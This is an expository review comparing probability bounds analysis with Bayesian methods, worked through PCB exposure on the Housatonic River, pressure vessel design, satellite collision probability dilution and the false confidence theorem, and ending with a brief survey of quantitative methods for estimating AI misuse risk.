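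The envelope is a safer guide to whether a study is worth its cost. A study that costs less than the envelope's lower end is worthwhile under every distribution, and one that costs more than its upper end is worthwhile under none. Analysts can't rely on the extreme distributions to find the upper end, because the distribution that gives the highest value may lie between them. In Iskandar's health example, checking only the extreme distributions gives a maximum of £349, but the true maximum is £514. An analyst who relied on the lower figure would wrongly conclude that no distribution could justify paying £400.

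E-admissibility and maximality can permit several policies, so they do not give a single value for information. Iskandar says that an analyst who uses them needs a further convention for choosing or reporting. The charge that imprecise methods lack a rule is therefore partly right for these two criteria.

### Limits that proponents concede

Some indecision comes from the way analysts record their knowledge and not from the evidence. In his 2007 talk, Ferson adapted a list from Walley of four things that p-boxes cannot do:

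- represent comparative judgements, such as "A is at least as likely as B"
- give the unique expectations that decisions need
- give the unique conditional probabilities that inferences need
- keep the best possible bounds through updating.

Walley illustrates the first three with a football match. Someone judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These judgements put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. But the intervals also allow a probability of 1/3 for a win and 1/2 for a draw, which contradicts the judgement that a win is at least as likely as a draw.

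The lost information can change a decision. A bet that gains $6 on a win and loses $6 on a draw has an expected value of at least zero under the original judgements. With only the intervals, the expected value could be as low as −$1, so a cautious person would refuse the bet. If that person learns that the team did not lose, the probability of a win is at least 1/2 under the judgements but could be as low as 2/5 under the intervals.

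The same match shows why a decision-maker cannot simply use the midpoint of each interval. The midpoints are about 42% for a win, 38% for a draw and 17% for a loss, which total slightly less than 96%. Someone who sold a $100 ticket on each result at these prices, one at a time, would collect about $96 and owe $100. Elga had already objected that a midpoint rule gives people exact betting prices, which intervals were supposed to avoid. Elga's correction adds, citing the philosopher Sarah Moss, that people who follow the rule do not always bet like anyone with precise probabilities.

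Walley illustrates updating with two fair coin tosses whose dependence is unknown. Suppose someone learns that at least one toss landed heads. After conditioning on this, every distribution in the original credal set still makes "heads then tails" as likely as "tails then heads". The updated intervals put each probability between 0 and 1/2 but don't record that the two are equal. A bet that wins $10 on one outcome and loses $10 on the other has an expected value of zero, but someone who kept only the intervals could only place it between −$5 and $5.

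Belief functions cannot represent even the starting point of this example exactly. For any two events, a belief function must satisfy

Bel(A or B) + Bel(A and B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B).

Suppose each of two coin tosses has a ½ chance of heads, but the dependence between them is unknown. By the Fréchet bounds, the chance of at least one head could be as low as ½, and the chance of two heads could be zero. These two lower bounds sum to ½, while the lower bounds for heads on each toss sum to 1. A belief function requires the first sum to be at least as large as the second, so it cannot represent these bounds exactly. This is a serious limitation because risk assessments often involve two well-understood events whose dependence is unknown.

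Walley's remedy is to record bounds on the expected values of gambles as well as on the probabilities of events, which preserves almost all the information in the credal set. This avoids most of the problems on Ferson's list, but it gives up much of the simplicity that makes p-boxes attractive. For decisions about research, Iskandar warns that an analyst cannot calculate the value of perfect information from a separate p-box for each option, because it depends on how the benefits of the options vary together.

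Even the best bounds may not help a decision-maker who wants one number. Dubois and Guyonnet, who favour imprecise methods, admit that intervals "may become an impediment at the decision-making stage". When an interval does not settle a decision, Ferson recommends using it to identify which inputs need more study, or applying another criterion within the bounds.

Dubois and Guyonnet propose such a criterion for when nobody can collect more evidence. They combine the optimistic and pessimistic ends of the interval into a single index, with a weight that reflects the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity. Using only the optimistic end would be unacceptable to a risk-averse public, and the pessimistic end alone would ignore all the evidence for lower estimates.

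In the safety case with a risk between one in a million and one in 100, a weighted average of the two ends would meet a limit of one in 1,000 only if the optimistic end had a weight above 90%. The Bayesian assessor had in effect given it 99%. Both approaches therefore need a judgement that goes beyond the evidence. Dubois and Guyonnet leave it to the decision-maker at the end, while a Bayesian analyst makes it at the beginning, often separately for every uncertain input.

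## Wide bounds in a river assessment and a pressure vessel design

How wide a p-box's bounds can be and still be useful depends on the decision. Critics often say that the bounds in real assessments are too wide to be useful at all. In his 2007 talk, Ferson gave an example from the Housatonic River in Massachusetts and Connecticut, where people hunt and eat waterfowl contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. He took it from an April 2003 health risk assessment of the site, which his firm, Applied Biomathematics, wrote with two other consultancies.

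### Hunters on the Housatonic

The assessment calculates a hazard quotient for each adult hunter, which is the hunter's daily dose divided by the tolerable daily dose:

HQ = (EF × IR × C × (1 − LOSS)) / (AT × BW × RfD).

A quotient above 1 means that the hunter takes in more than the tolerable dose, though not necessarily that they will become ill.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| EF, meals of waterfowl a year | 1 to 52, mean 5.4, standard deviation 10 |
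| IR, portion size | 1.5 to 675 g, mean 188, standard deviation 113 |
| C, average PCB concentration in the meat | 7.1 to 9.73 mg/kg |
| LOSS, share of PCBs lost in cooking | 0 |
| AT, averaging time | 365.25 days a year |
| BW, body weight | lognormal, mean 171 lb for men and 145 lb for women, standard deviation 30 lb for each |
| RfD, tolerable dose | 0.00002 mg per kg of body weight a day |

For meals and portions, Ferson allows every distribution with the stated range, mean and standard deviation. A single hunter's quotient could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1,230. The bounds on three summary figures are also wide:

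| Summary figure | Bounds | Compared with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.8 to 31 | above |
| Median | 0.6 to 55 | could be either |
| 95th percentile | 3.5 to 384 | above |

If the average hunter's quotient must not exceed 1, the river fails under every distribution in the p-box. It also fails if 95% of hunters must have quotients below 1, even though the upper bound on the 95th percentile is more than 100 times the lower one. The result is undecided only under a rule based on the median.

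Official judgements of the river are consistent with the bounds. Eating its fish and waterfowl is a public health hazard under the criteria of the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry. Such a judgement depends on whether exposure is too high, and a mean between 3.8 and 31 is precise enough to decide that. However, the agreement does not show that officials relied on the bounds.

The bounds are guaranteed only if the inputs are right. The figures for meals come from 23 people, and Ferson's calculation treats their mean and standard deviation as exact. The conclusion about the mean quotient does not depend heavily on those two values. If every hunter ate only one meal a year, at the lowest concentration, the mean quotient would still be about 2.7, provided portion size was unrelated to body weight.

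### The missing fact behind the median

The median quotient can fall below 1 if the heavier half of the hunters eat small portions once a year and the lighter half eat large ones. If portion size is independent of body weight, fewer than 40% of hunters could have a quotient below 1 under the stated inputs, so the median would have to be above 1.

The rule based on the median therefore depends on something researchers could learn by asking hunters what they weigh and how much they eat. If all the inputs were independent, the bounds on the mean would also narrow from 3.8 and 31 to about 14 and 20. The remaining width comes from the PCB concentration.

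A Bayesian would assign distributions to meals and portions. Independent lognormal distributions with the same means and standard deviations give a median of about 7 and a 95th percentile of about 60. But if 84% of hunters eat one meal a year and the rest eat about 28, which gives the same mean and standard deviation for meals, the median falls from about 7 to about 3. Both medians are above 1, so the choice between them matters only if the regulator needs to know how large the excess is.

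The assessors already had some evidence from the 23 answers about which shape is closer to the truth. Reducing those answers to a range, a mean and a standard deviation discards information about how many hunters eat only one meal. Ferson himself says that bounds must reflect all the available information, so this part of the Bayesian complaint applies to how he built this p-box, not to p-boxes in general.

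### Setting a clean-up target

Wide bounds cause more trouble when a regulator has to decide how far to clean the river. The average quotient is proportional to the PCB concentration, so if nothing else changes, Ferson's bounds imply that a concentration below about 0.31 mg/kg would keep the average at or below 1 under every distribution. Above about 1.9 mg/kg, the average would exceed 1 under every distribution. Between those levels, the bounds do not show whether the clean-up has gone far enough.

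A regulator who wants a guarantee would have to choose a target of 0.31. If all the inputs are independent, about 0.49 is enough. Whether the stricter target is worthwhile depends on the cost of removing the extra PCBs and the harm from leaving them, neither of which appears in the hazard quotient.

Calculating such targets takes some care. In another of Ferson's examples, a dose must stay below 32 and equals concentration times intake, where intake ranges from 2 to 8. The concentration must therefore stay below 4, which is 32 divided by the highest intake. Dividing by the lowest intake instead would give a limit of 16, and at that concentration someone with an intake of 8 would get a dose of 128.

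Bounds can also make two options look harder to compare than they are. Suppose birds on one stretch of the river have twice the PCB concentration of birds on another. The p-boxes for hunters on the two stretches would overlap almost entirely, yet any given hunter would get half the dose from the cleaner birds. *Eliminating Design Alternatives Based on Imprecise Information* (Rekuc, Aughenbaugh and colleagues, 2006) calls this shared uncertainty. It advises engineers to compare designs under the same unknown conditions, such as the same air temperature, before concluding from overlapping intervals that they can't choose between them.

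Paredis and Bras, in *Managing Uncertainty in Environmentally Benign Design and Manufacture*, say that probability bounds analysis has a built-in sensitivity analysis, because the result shows whether to decide now or collect more information. They compare two kinds of car oil filter. A steel filter has a smaller initial environmental impact, but the owner throws away the whole unit at each change. An aluminium filter has a large initial impact, but its casing is reusable. The better choice depends on how many filters a car uses, which might be from 5 to 40. If the aluminium filter had the smaller total impact after 4 changes, the width of that range would not matter. If it took 20 changes, the manufacturer would need to learn more about its customers.

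### A pressure vessel designed twice

The Housatonic case shows that wide bounds can settle a decision, but not that they lead to better decisions than precise probabilities do. Jason Aughenbaugh and Christiaan Paredis tested whether they do in a computer experiment on a pressure vessel. The designer chooses the wall thickness, weighing the risk of a burst against the steel wasted on a thicker wall.

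Aughenbaugh and Paredis (2006), in *Why are intervals and imprecision important in engineering design?*, explain how to build a p-box for the strength of a new steel. Engineers know that the strength follows a normal distribution, but tests are expensive and they have only a small sample. After n tests with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the confidence interval for the true mean is

x̄ ± t × s/√n,

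where t comes from Student's t-distribution. A similar formula gives an interval for the true variance. The p-box contains every normal distribution whose mean and variance lie in these two intervals. For example, if ten tests give a mean of 400 megapascals (MPa) and a standard deviation of 20, the 95% intervals are 386 to 414 for the mean and 14 to 37 for the standard deviation.

In the experiment, one designer used the normal distribution that best fitted the sample, and the other used a p-box. A supervisor knew the true distribution of strengths, gave the designers only partial information about it and scored the finished vessels. *Optimization Under Uncertainty Versus Algebraic Heuristics* (Binder and Paredis, 2017) uses the term "omniscient supervisor" for this role. The p-box designs had higher expected utility on average when the data left a lot of imprecision. Aughenbaugh and Paredis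 conclude that p-boxes lead to better decisions, on average, for high-risk applications.

This is good evidence against the best-fit method, because a small sample often understates the true spread of strengths and the best-fit designer does not allow for that. It is weaker evidence against Bayesian methods, because a careful Bayesian would not treat the best-fitting distribution as the true one.

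### Would a fuller Bayesian treatment have closed the gap?

A Bayesian can put a prior on the unknown mean and standard deviation and update it with the same test results. With a standard prior that favours no particular values, the distribution for the strength of the next piece of steel is a Student's t-distribution, which gives very low strengths more probability than the best-fit normal does.

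Suppose a designer has results from ten tests and wants each vessel to have at most a 0.1% chance of bursting. The table below compares the best-fit method, this Bayesian method and the cautious method of using the weakest distribution in the 95% p-box. The first two columns of figures show what would happen if the designer repeated the ten tests many times. The last column is for a sample with a mean of 400 MPa and a standard deviation of 20 MPa.

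| Method | Average chance of bursting | Samples that lead to a chance above 0.1% | Extra wall thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fit normal | 0.8% | 56% | none |
| Bayesian | 0.1% | 12% | 9% |
| P-box | 0.01% | 1% | 24% |

In the experiment, the best-fit vessels burst about eight times as often as intended. Bayesian updating corrects this fault, meeting the target on average with much less steel than the p-box needs. With five tests, the best-fit vessels would burst 24 times as often as intended. The Bayesian wall would be 39% thicker than the best-fit wall, and the p-box wall 71% thicker. With 30 tests, the extra thickness falls to 2% and 9%.

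The p-box still offers more protection against an unlucky sample. A Bayesian design based on ten tests misses the target about one time in eight, because the pieces of steel tested happen to be unusually strong or unusually alike. A regulator who certifies one design for thousands of vessels may care more about this risk than about the average over many designs.

A Bayesian can respond by including the cost of failure in the decision. If a burst costs $100,000, reducing its chance from 0.1% to 0.01% is worth about $90 per vessel. If the extra steel costs less than that, a Bayesian who maximises expected utility would also choose a thicker wall. In a simulation that draws the true strengths from a known distribution, no method can do better on average than a Bayesian who uses that distribution as the prior. Real designers do not have this assurance because their prior may be wrong.

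Paredis later took the Bayesian side. Some researchers recommend alternatives to Bayesian probability when data are scarce, but Binder and Paredis write that nobody has demonstrated that these alternatives have any advantage. Their experiment compared a design based on Student's t-distribution with one based on the usual engineering code, which divides the average strength by a safety factor of 3.5. The experiment did not include p-boxes.

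They simulated designers who had 24 to 36 strength tests and faced a cost of $80,000 to $120,000 for each failed vessel. The probabilistic method usually did better than the safety factor, but it did worse when tests were few and failures expensive. In those cases, the probabilistic designer's walls were thicker on average than the safety factor required, which wasted steel, but an occasional run of strong samples led to a very thin wall and many failures.

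Inexperienced designers also did worse than the safety factor in some cases with plenty of data. They used a simple formula that gave a lower stress than the supervisor's formula, and the extra tests made them more confident in walls that were too thin. Experienced designers avoided this by treating the error in the formula as another uncertain quantity.

The size of this effect is doubtful, because the supervisor's formula leaves out some terms of the standard von Mises stress, a measure that combines stresses in different directions. For a thin wall, the supervisor's formula gives a stress about 12% higher than the simple formula does, while the standard one gives a stress about 13% lower. The inexperienced designers might therefore have been cautious by the standard formula. P-boxes have the same general problem, because bounds on the strength of steel do not cover an error in the stress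 calculation unless the analyst adds bounds for it.

### Supplying information or accepting the width

As with unknown dependence, Ferson says that people who find the bounds too wide should supply the missing information or accept the width. In the Housatonic case, a survey of hunters' weights and portions might settle the question about the median. For the vessel, more strength tests would supply the missing information. *Applying Information Economics and Imprecise Probabilities to Data Collection in Design* shows how to bound the value of such tests before paying for them.

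Ferson also makes the opposite complaint about conventional probability, that it seems to "manufacture certainty out of nothing", at least when analysts apply it naively. Suppose an analyst adds 40 quantities and knows only that each lies between 0 and 1. The total could be anything from 0 to 40. If the analyst assigns the quantities independent uniform distributions, the total has a 95% chance of lying between about 16 and 24. Adding more unknown quantities in this way makes the total more precise relative to its size, although the analyst has learned nothing about any of them.

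A Bayesian can reply that this precision comes from assuming independence, and that a model can include a common cause, such as an error in the instrument that produced all 40 figures. This reply is sound if the analyst knows such an error is possible. If nobody has thought of it, the Bayesian figure will be too precise, while the interval from 0 to 40 will still contain the answer.

Bayesians mainly answer that analysts usually know more than their bounds express. For example, few people who know hunters would believe that the heavier half eat tiny portions while the lighter half eat large ones. Ferson accepts that bounds can leave out too much. He calls probability theory's treatment of ignorance "lying" because it implies more knowledge than the analyst has, and he calls interval analysis "cowardice" because it leaves out some of what the analyst knows. P-boxes are meant to avoid both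 problems, but they do so only if the analyst includes everything that is known.

Aughenbaugh and Paredis describe a strict subjectivist view on which people know their own probabilities by definition, because the probabilities are their beliefs. They reject this view for practical reasons. Even if an engineer has a precise belief about every input, finding out those beliefs takes time and money, so a designer normally has only partial information. With bounds, the designer can stop asking once the answer is clear enough for the decision.

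People's extra knowledge may also be less reliable than they think. Ferson reports that the 90% confidence intervals people give, including experts, typically contain the true value only 30% to 50% of the time. Similarly, about 70% of the error ranges on physicists' past measurements of the speed of light should have contained the true value, but fewer than half did.

Overconfidence is a reason to distrust a narrow Bayesian distribution based on judgement alone, but an expert who is too sure of a distribution may also set its bounds too narrowly. Ferson mentions a proposal to widen all bounds automatically. That would make them more reliable but leave more decisions unsettled.

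## Satellite collisions and the charge that precise posteriors mislead

A Bayesian posterior can be overconfident even when no expert judgement goes into it. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) make this charge against the collision probabilities that satellite operators calculate from tracking data. Unlike most of the objections so far, which were about the drawbacks of bounds, this one is about precise probabilities. Balch and colleagues conclude from it that analysts should not use precise probabilities to represent epistemic uncertainty at all.

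### How worse tracking lowers the probability

Operators use radar and other tracking data to estimate where two objects will be when they pass closest. They usually describe the uncertainty in these estimates with a normal distribution. They then project the difference between the two positions onto the plane perpendicular to the objects' relative motion. The objects collide if the true displacement in that plane is no longer than R, the sum of their radii. The collision probability is therefore the share of the normal distribution that lies inside a circle of radius R.

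Suppose the tracking error has the same standard deviation, σ, in both directions of the plane. If the best estimate is a direct hit, the probability is

P = 1 − exp(−R²/2σ²).

For a combined radius of 10 metres, the table gives this probability and the one for an estimated miss of 100 metres.

| Tracking error σ | Estimated direct hit | Estimated miss of 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.39 | almost 0 |
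| 30 m | 0.054 | 0.0002 |
| 70 m | 0.010 | 0.0037 |
| 100 m | 0.005 | 0.0030 |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

In the last column, the probability first rises as tracking gets worse, because a collision becomes more consistent with the data. It peaks at an error of about 70 metres, then falls because the distribution spreads over a larger area while the circle stays the same size, so less of the distribution lies inside it. Engineers call this fall "probability dilution".

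Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, report that NASA's team acts on collision probabilities above 1 in 10,000. In a filing with US regulators, SpaceX (2026) gives a threshold of 3 in 10 million for its Starlink satellites. When tracking data indicate a direct hit, the calculated probability is above both thresholds if the tracking error is 10 or 100 metres. If the error is 1,000 metres, the probability is still above SpaceX's threshold but only half of NASA's. An estimated direct hit gives the highest probability possible for a given error, so at 1,000 metres no tracking result could trigger a manoeuvre under NASA's rule. The analyst would always be at least 99.995% confident of a miss, even if the satellites were about to collide.

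Balch and colleagues say that tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres and can grow to kilometres in predictions more than a week ahead, so an error over ten times the combined radius is normal.

They trace the problem to the difference between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. If one of two satellites on a collision course were tumbling and had a faulty thruster that pushed it in a random direction, stronger pushes would make a collision less likely, and a lower calculated probability would be correct. Tracking the same satellite with a worse radar also lowers the calculated probability, but a collision is no less likely because the radar does not move the satellite.

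The formula also shows how often a threshold would catch a real collision. If the satellites are heading for a direct hit, the estimated miss differs from zero only because of tracking error. The chance that the calculated probability exceeds a threshold T is then about

1 − 2Tσ²/R²,

or zero if this is negative. With a combined radius of 10 metres, NASA's threshold would catch 98% of direct hits at an error of 100 metres, 50% at 500 metres and none above about 710 metres. At 1,000 metres, SpaceX's threshold would still catch 99.4%.

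Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, applied this approximation to records from 2021 to 2024, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a decision one day ahead. The average detection rates, which they call surprisingly low, were 71% for the Terra satellite, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi space telescope.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that something similar can happen with any posterior that has a bounded density, whatever the prior. Let θ be the true value of the unknown and let Bel(A) be the posterior probability of a claim A. For any θ, and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a claim A that excludes θ, and is therefore false, such that

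Pr(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p.

Here Pr is the probability over repeated data sets, with θ fixed. For example, with α = 0.05 and p = 0.99, there is always some false claim that the posterior gives a probability of at least 95% in at least 99% of data sets.

The proof is that if the density is bounded, a small enough region around the true value can contain only a little of the posterior probability. The rest goes to the false claim that the truth lies outside this region.

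For the satellites, the posterior density never exceeds 1/(2πσ²), so a circle of radius r never has a probability above r²/(2σ²). With a tracking error of 1,000 metres, a circle of radius 316 metres around the true displacement has a probability of at most 5%. The posterior always gives at least 95% to the false claim that the true displacement is outside this circle. Better data shrink the circle but do not remove it. With an error of 10 metres, the same is true of a circle of radius 3.2 metres.

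The false confidence theorem shows that a posterior is likely to strongly support some false claim, not that it supports most false claims. That claim depends on the true value, so nobody can identify it from the data, and it may be one that nobody cares about. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check case by case whether the affected claims matter. Such claims matter for satellites because "no collision" excludes only a small region of possible values.

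*Possibilistic inferential models* rejects the criticism that the theorem concerns only trivial claims. It argues that the size of a hypothesis does not determine whether it is true, so size should not affect how reliable the inference is. A Bayesian will disagree, because a claim that excludes only a tiny region is nearly always true if the true value could be almost anywhere.

The theorem also holds the true value fixed, while Bayesians average over its possible values. If the prior matches how often each true value occurs, about 99% of the claims with a posterior probability of 99% are true. Only the other 1% are cases of false confidence, but they could include every collision.

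### Belief with a guaranteed error rate

Balch and colleagues want any method of inference to meet a condition that they take from earlier work by Martin and Liu. For every false claim A and every α,

Pr(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α.

A false claim would then reach a belief of 99% in at most 1% of data sets. Ordinary probabilities cannot guarantee this because they are additive, so any probability the analyst withholds from "collision" goes to "no collision". A belief function can leave that probability uncommitted.

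Ordinary confidence regions meet the condition if analysts interpret them cautiously. Suppose an analyst gives a belief of 0.95 to every claim that holds for every value in a 95% confidence region, and zero to every other claim. A false claim can receive a belief of 0.95 only when the region misses the true value, which happens in at most 5% of data sets.

*Possibilistic inferential models* reviews a finer version that uses every confidence level at once and needs no prior. Such a model first measures how well each possible value fits the data, relative to the best-fitting value. Martin and colleagues define the plausibility of a value as the chance, if that value were true, of getting data that fit it at least as badly as the observed data. A claim is as plausible as the most plausible value it includes, and the belief in a claim is 1 minus the plausibility of its negation.

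Applied to the satellites, this gives a displacement at distance d from the estimate a plausibility of exp(−d²/2σ²). If the estimated miss, D, is larger than R, the nearest displacement that would cause a collision is D − R away, so the plausibility of a collision is

exp(−(D − R)²/2σ²).

| Tracking error σ | Bayesian probability, estimated miss of 100 m | Plausibility of a collision |
|---|---|---|
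| 10 m | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 30 m | 0.0002 | 0.011 |
| 70 m | 0.0037 | 0.44 |
| 100 m | 0.0030 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.996 |

The plausibility of a collision keeps rising as tracking gets worse, so there is no dilution. For an estimated direct hit, the plausibility is always 1, and the belief equals the Bayesian probability from the first table. With an error of 1,000 metres, the analyst would report an interval from 0.00005 to 1. This shows that the data do not rule out a collision, but the interval is almost as wide as possible.

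The error guarantee still gives operators a usable rule. If they manoeuvre whenever the plausibility of a collision exceeds 0.001, they will fail to move at most 0.1% of the satellites on a collision course, however bad the tracking is. But they must also move for any estimated miss distance below about 380 metres when the tracking error is 100 metres, and below about 3.7 kilometres when it is 1,000 metres.

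Balch and colleagues propose a simpler rule of the same kind. Operators draw an ellipsoid extending four standard deviations around each satellite's estimated position, and manoeuvre if the ellipsoids overlap. They should also allow for the size of the satellites. Each ellipsoid contains the true position with 99.9% confidence. By the Fréchet bounds, one or both ellipsoids miss the true position at most 0.227% of the time, even if the errors are dependent, so at most 0.227% of collision courses go undetected. The share of close approaches that end in a collision would be far smaller, because few satellites that pass near each other are on a collision course.

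The guarantee assumes that the tracking errors are normal, unbiased and as large as operators report. SpaceX complains that some operators publish unrealistically small uncertainties. Such figures would make both the ellipsoid too small and the Bayesian probability wrong.

### Is the flat prior at fault?

The standard calculation assumes that every displacement in the plane was equally likely before tracking. Morris and colleagues point out that this flat prior is not a true probability distribution, since it puts infinite weight outside the collision circle. A Bayesian can therefore attribute the misleading results to the prior and continue to use Bayesian inference.

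As with the component that never failed, the choice of a neutral prior is not obvious. An analyst could treat every distance as equally likely instead of every position, which gives more weight to near misses. For an estimated direct hit, the collision probability is then 0.68 at a tracking error of 10 metres, 0.080 at 100 metres and 0.0080 at 1,000 metres. The last figure is 160 times the one from the standard prior and well above NASA's threshold. This change weakens dilution but does not remove it, because at large errors the probability still falls tenfold, rather than a hundredfold, each time the error grows tenfold.

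The best prior would describe how often each displacement occurs. Morris and colleagues tried to estimate one from Hubble telescope records, using a gamma distribution for the distance. The fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake of their own, though the researchers who proposed the method had also struggled with it. Most of the data come from wide misses, while the collision probability depends on the very few close ones. The Bayesian reply is sound in principle, but operators do not yet have the prior it needs.

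Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, say that a vague prior on one quantity can cause trouble when analysts ask about a nonlinear function of it. Here the prior is on position, and distance is a nonlinear function of position. Errors in two directions tend to make the estimated distance too long, and its square exceeds the true squared distance by 2σ² on average. With a flat prior, the posterior mean of the squared distance adds another 2σ² to the squared estimate, whereas an unbiased estimate would subtract 2σ² from it.

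Cunen and colleagues recommend a confidence distribution for the distance itself. It looks like a posterior, but its intervals contain the true distance at the stated rate. The confidence that the distance is below δ is the probability that the estimated distance would be at least as large as the one observed if the true distance were δ.

In their example, the combined radius is 2 and the true distance is 1.99, so the satellites will just collide. The tracking error is 2.5 and the estimated distance is 5. The Bayesian calculation gives a 5% chance of a collision, while the confidence distribution gives 22%. The Bayesian 90% interval for the distance runs from 2.01 to 9.57 and just excludes the true distance, while the confidence interval runs from 0 to 8.63. In their simulations of 100,000 data sets at each of several noise levels, the Bayesian method assigned a higher probability to a miss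 as the noise grew. The confidence distribution assigned over 95% confidence to a miss in only about 5% of data sets.

Martin, Balch and Ferson replied in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (2021) that confidence distributions are also additive, so the theorem still applies. When the true distance was 2, the false claim that it was below 1.5 or above 2.5 tended to get high confidence. They conceded that satellite navigators need only one-sided claims such as "the distance is below R", for which confidence distributions are reliable. Cunen and colleagues' proposal therefore works for satellites but cannot replace the posterior in every use.

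The reply converts the confidence distribution into plausibilities. In the example above, this gives a belief of 0.56 that the satellites will miss, compared with 0.78 from the confidence distribution and 0.95 from the posterior.

But bounds alone do not solve the problem. The reply cites a finding that false confidence also affects a confidence box, a p-box built from confidence intervals, for the probability of success in repeated trials. Ferson, O'Rawe and Balch write in *Computing with Confidence* that the confidence box for this probability has the same form as the imprecise beta model.

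Confidence distributions can also give odd results. If the estimate predicts a direct hit, the confidence in a collision is 100%, even when the tracking error is 1,000 kilometres. Nobody should treat that number as the chance of a collision. Balch and colleagues admit that an inference can have good error rates and still be plainly counterintuitive.

### When a low probability is right

A probability of 0.00005 may also be correct. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman compare the satellites to two cars in a large car park. If all anyone knows is that both cars are somewhere in it, they are probably not side by side, because few of the possible arrangements would put them there. The low probability that they are side by side is not evidence that they are far apart.

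Suppose that true displacements are spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 20 kilometres. Before tracking, the chance of a collision is 1 in 4 million. If tracking then estimates a direct hit, with an error of 1,000 metres, the chance rises to 1 in 20,000, which is 200 times as high. Operators who manoeuvred after every such estimate would avoid about one collision for every 20,000 manoeuvres.

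An operator deciding about one encounter knows the tracking result but not whether the satellites are on a collision course, so the Bayesian figure is the relevant one if the prior is right. An agency setting a rule for thousands of encounters also needs the error guarantee, because it has to know what share of collisions the rule would catch.

A Bayesian decision also depends on how bad each outcome is. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 treats a collision as 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre. If the collision probability is 0.00005, the expected loss from doing nothing is half the loss from a manoeuvre, so doing nothing is better.

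Getting more tracking data may be better still. If new data could cut the error from 1,000 metres to 10 before the decision, the operator would expect to manoeuvre in only about one in 1,000 such cases. The expected loss would fall almost to zero, so the new data would be worth nearly half the cost of a manoeuvre. If the same probability came from precise tracking, new data would be worth much less. A Bayesian analysis can therefore account for poor tracking, but only if the analyst includes the option to collect data and does not just compare the probability with a threshold. Balch and colleagues also advise operators to gather more data while there is time, so the two sides differ mainly about what to do when time has run out.

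### What operators can afford

NASA's team continues to use the collision probability. Hejduk and colleagues concede that a low probability based on poor tracking supports "no conclusion" about safety, but they recommend treating it like any other low probability. They presume a miss unless there is good evidence of danger, partly because manoeuvres interrupt a satellite's work and carry their own risks.

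They also argue that operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track. Hejduk and Snow estimate that such debris makes up about 92% of the objects in low orbits that could disable a satellite. Accepting that risk is a weak reason to ignore a danger that operators could avoid, but the untracked debris limits how much any manoeuvre rule can improve safety.

The workload is a better argument. Hejduk and Snow counted how many events each rule would flag per satellite per year, one day before closest approach:

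| Lowest point of orbit | Probability above 1 in 10,000 | Low only because of dilution | Overlap at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–800 km | 1.1 | 1.1 | 78 |
| 350–500 km | 7.8 | 3.5 | 247 |

The third column counts events whose probability is below the threshold but would exceed it at the peak of the dilution curve. For an estimated miss of 100 metres with an error of 1,000 metres, for instance, using the peak would raise the probability from 0.00005 to 0.0037, well above NASA's threshold. Hejduk and Snow think operators could probably handle these extra events, but that most could not or would not act on every overlap. Satcat, a commercial tool for assessing close approaches, already uses the peak probability and suggests requesting more tracking. Balch and colleagues doubt that this approach meets their condition, but they have not ruled it out.

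Some operators can manage far more manoeuvres than NASA's threshold requires. SpaceX reports more than 207,000 in the six months to the end of May 2026, or about 36 a year for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation one. The news article *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* describes SpaceX's collision avoidance system as autonomous. SpaceX also uses miss-distance criteria, and its probability threshold is lower than NASA's. The lower threshold does not remove dilution, but for a combined radius of 10 metres it raises the tracking error at which the probability can no longer trigger a manoeuvre from about 710 metres to about 13 kilometres.

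## Estimating AI misuse risk against a limit

People who estimate the risk that someone will use an AI model to cause serious harm have to judge whether that risk is acceptable. They have few records comparable to the years of tracking records that satellite operators can use to check their collision thresholds, and each new model can make their old estimates obsolete.

### How analysts quantify AI risk

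The main methods come from older industries. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a probabilistic risk assessment of reactor accidents, which split an accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI systems. Assessors look for capabilities, specialist knowledge and kinds of access that could make a system dangerous, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. They put likelihood and severity in broad bands instead of calculating exact figures from past failures.

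Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, go further by producing full distributions. For misuse, they estimate how many people or groups will try, how often each will try, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage it would do. Experts estimate each input first without AI, then with a hypothetical model that can solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. For each estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The analysts fit a distribution to each answer, usually a beta distribution, and run a Monte Carlo simulation through a Bayesian network. A single risk model can take the experts up to a month of part-time work.

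Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of them, and language models simulating experts gave estimates for all nine. The best AI systems of the time raised the expected damage in seven cases and lowered it in two. The models' responses suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetric than those for attacks without AI. Part of the apparent fall in risk came from losing the long upper tail of a distribution, which lowered the mean. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

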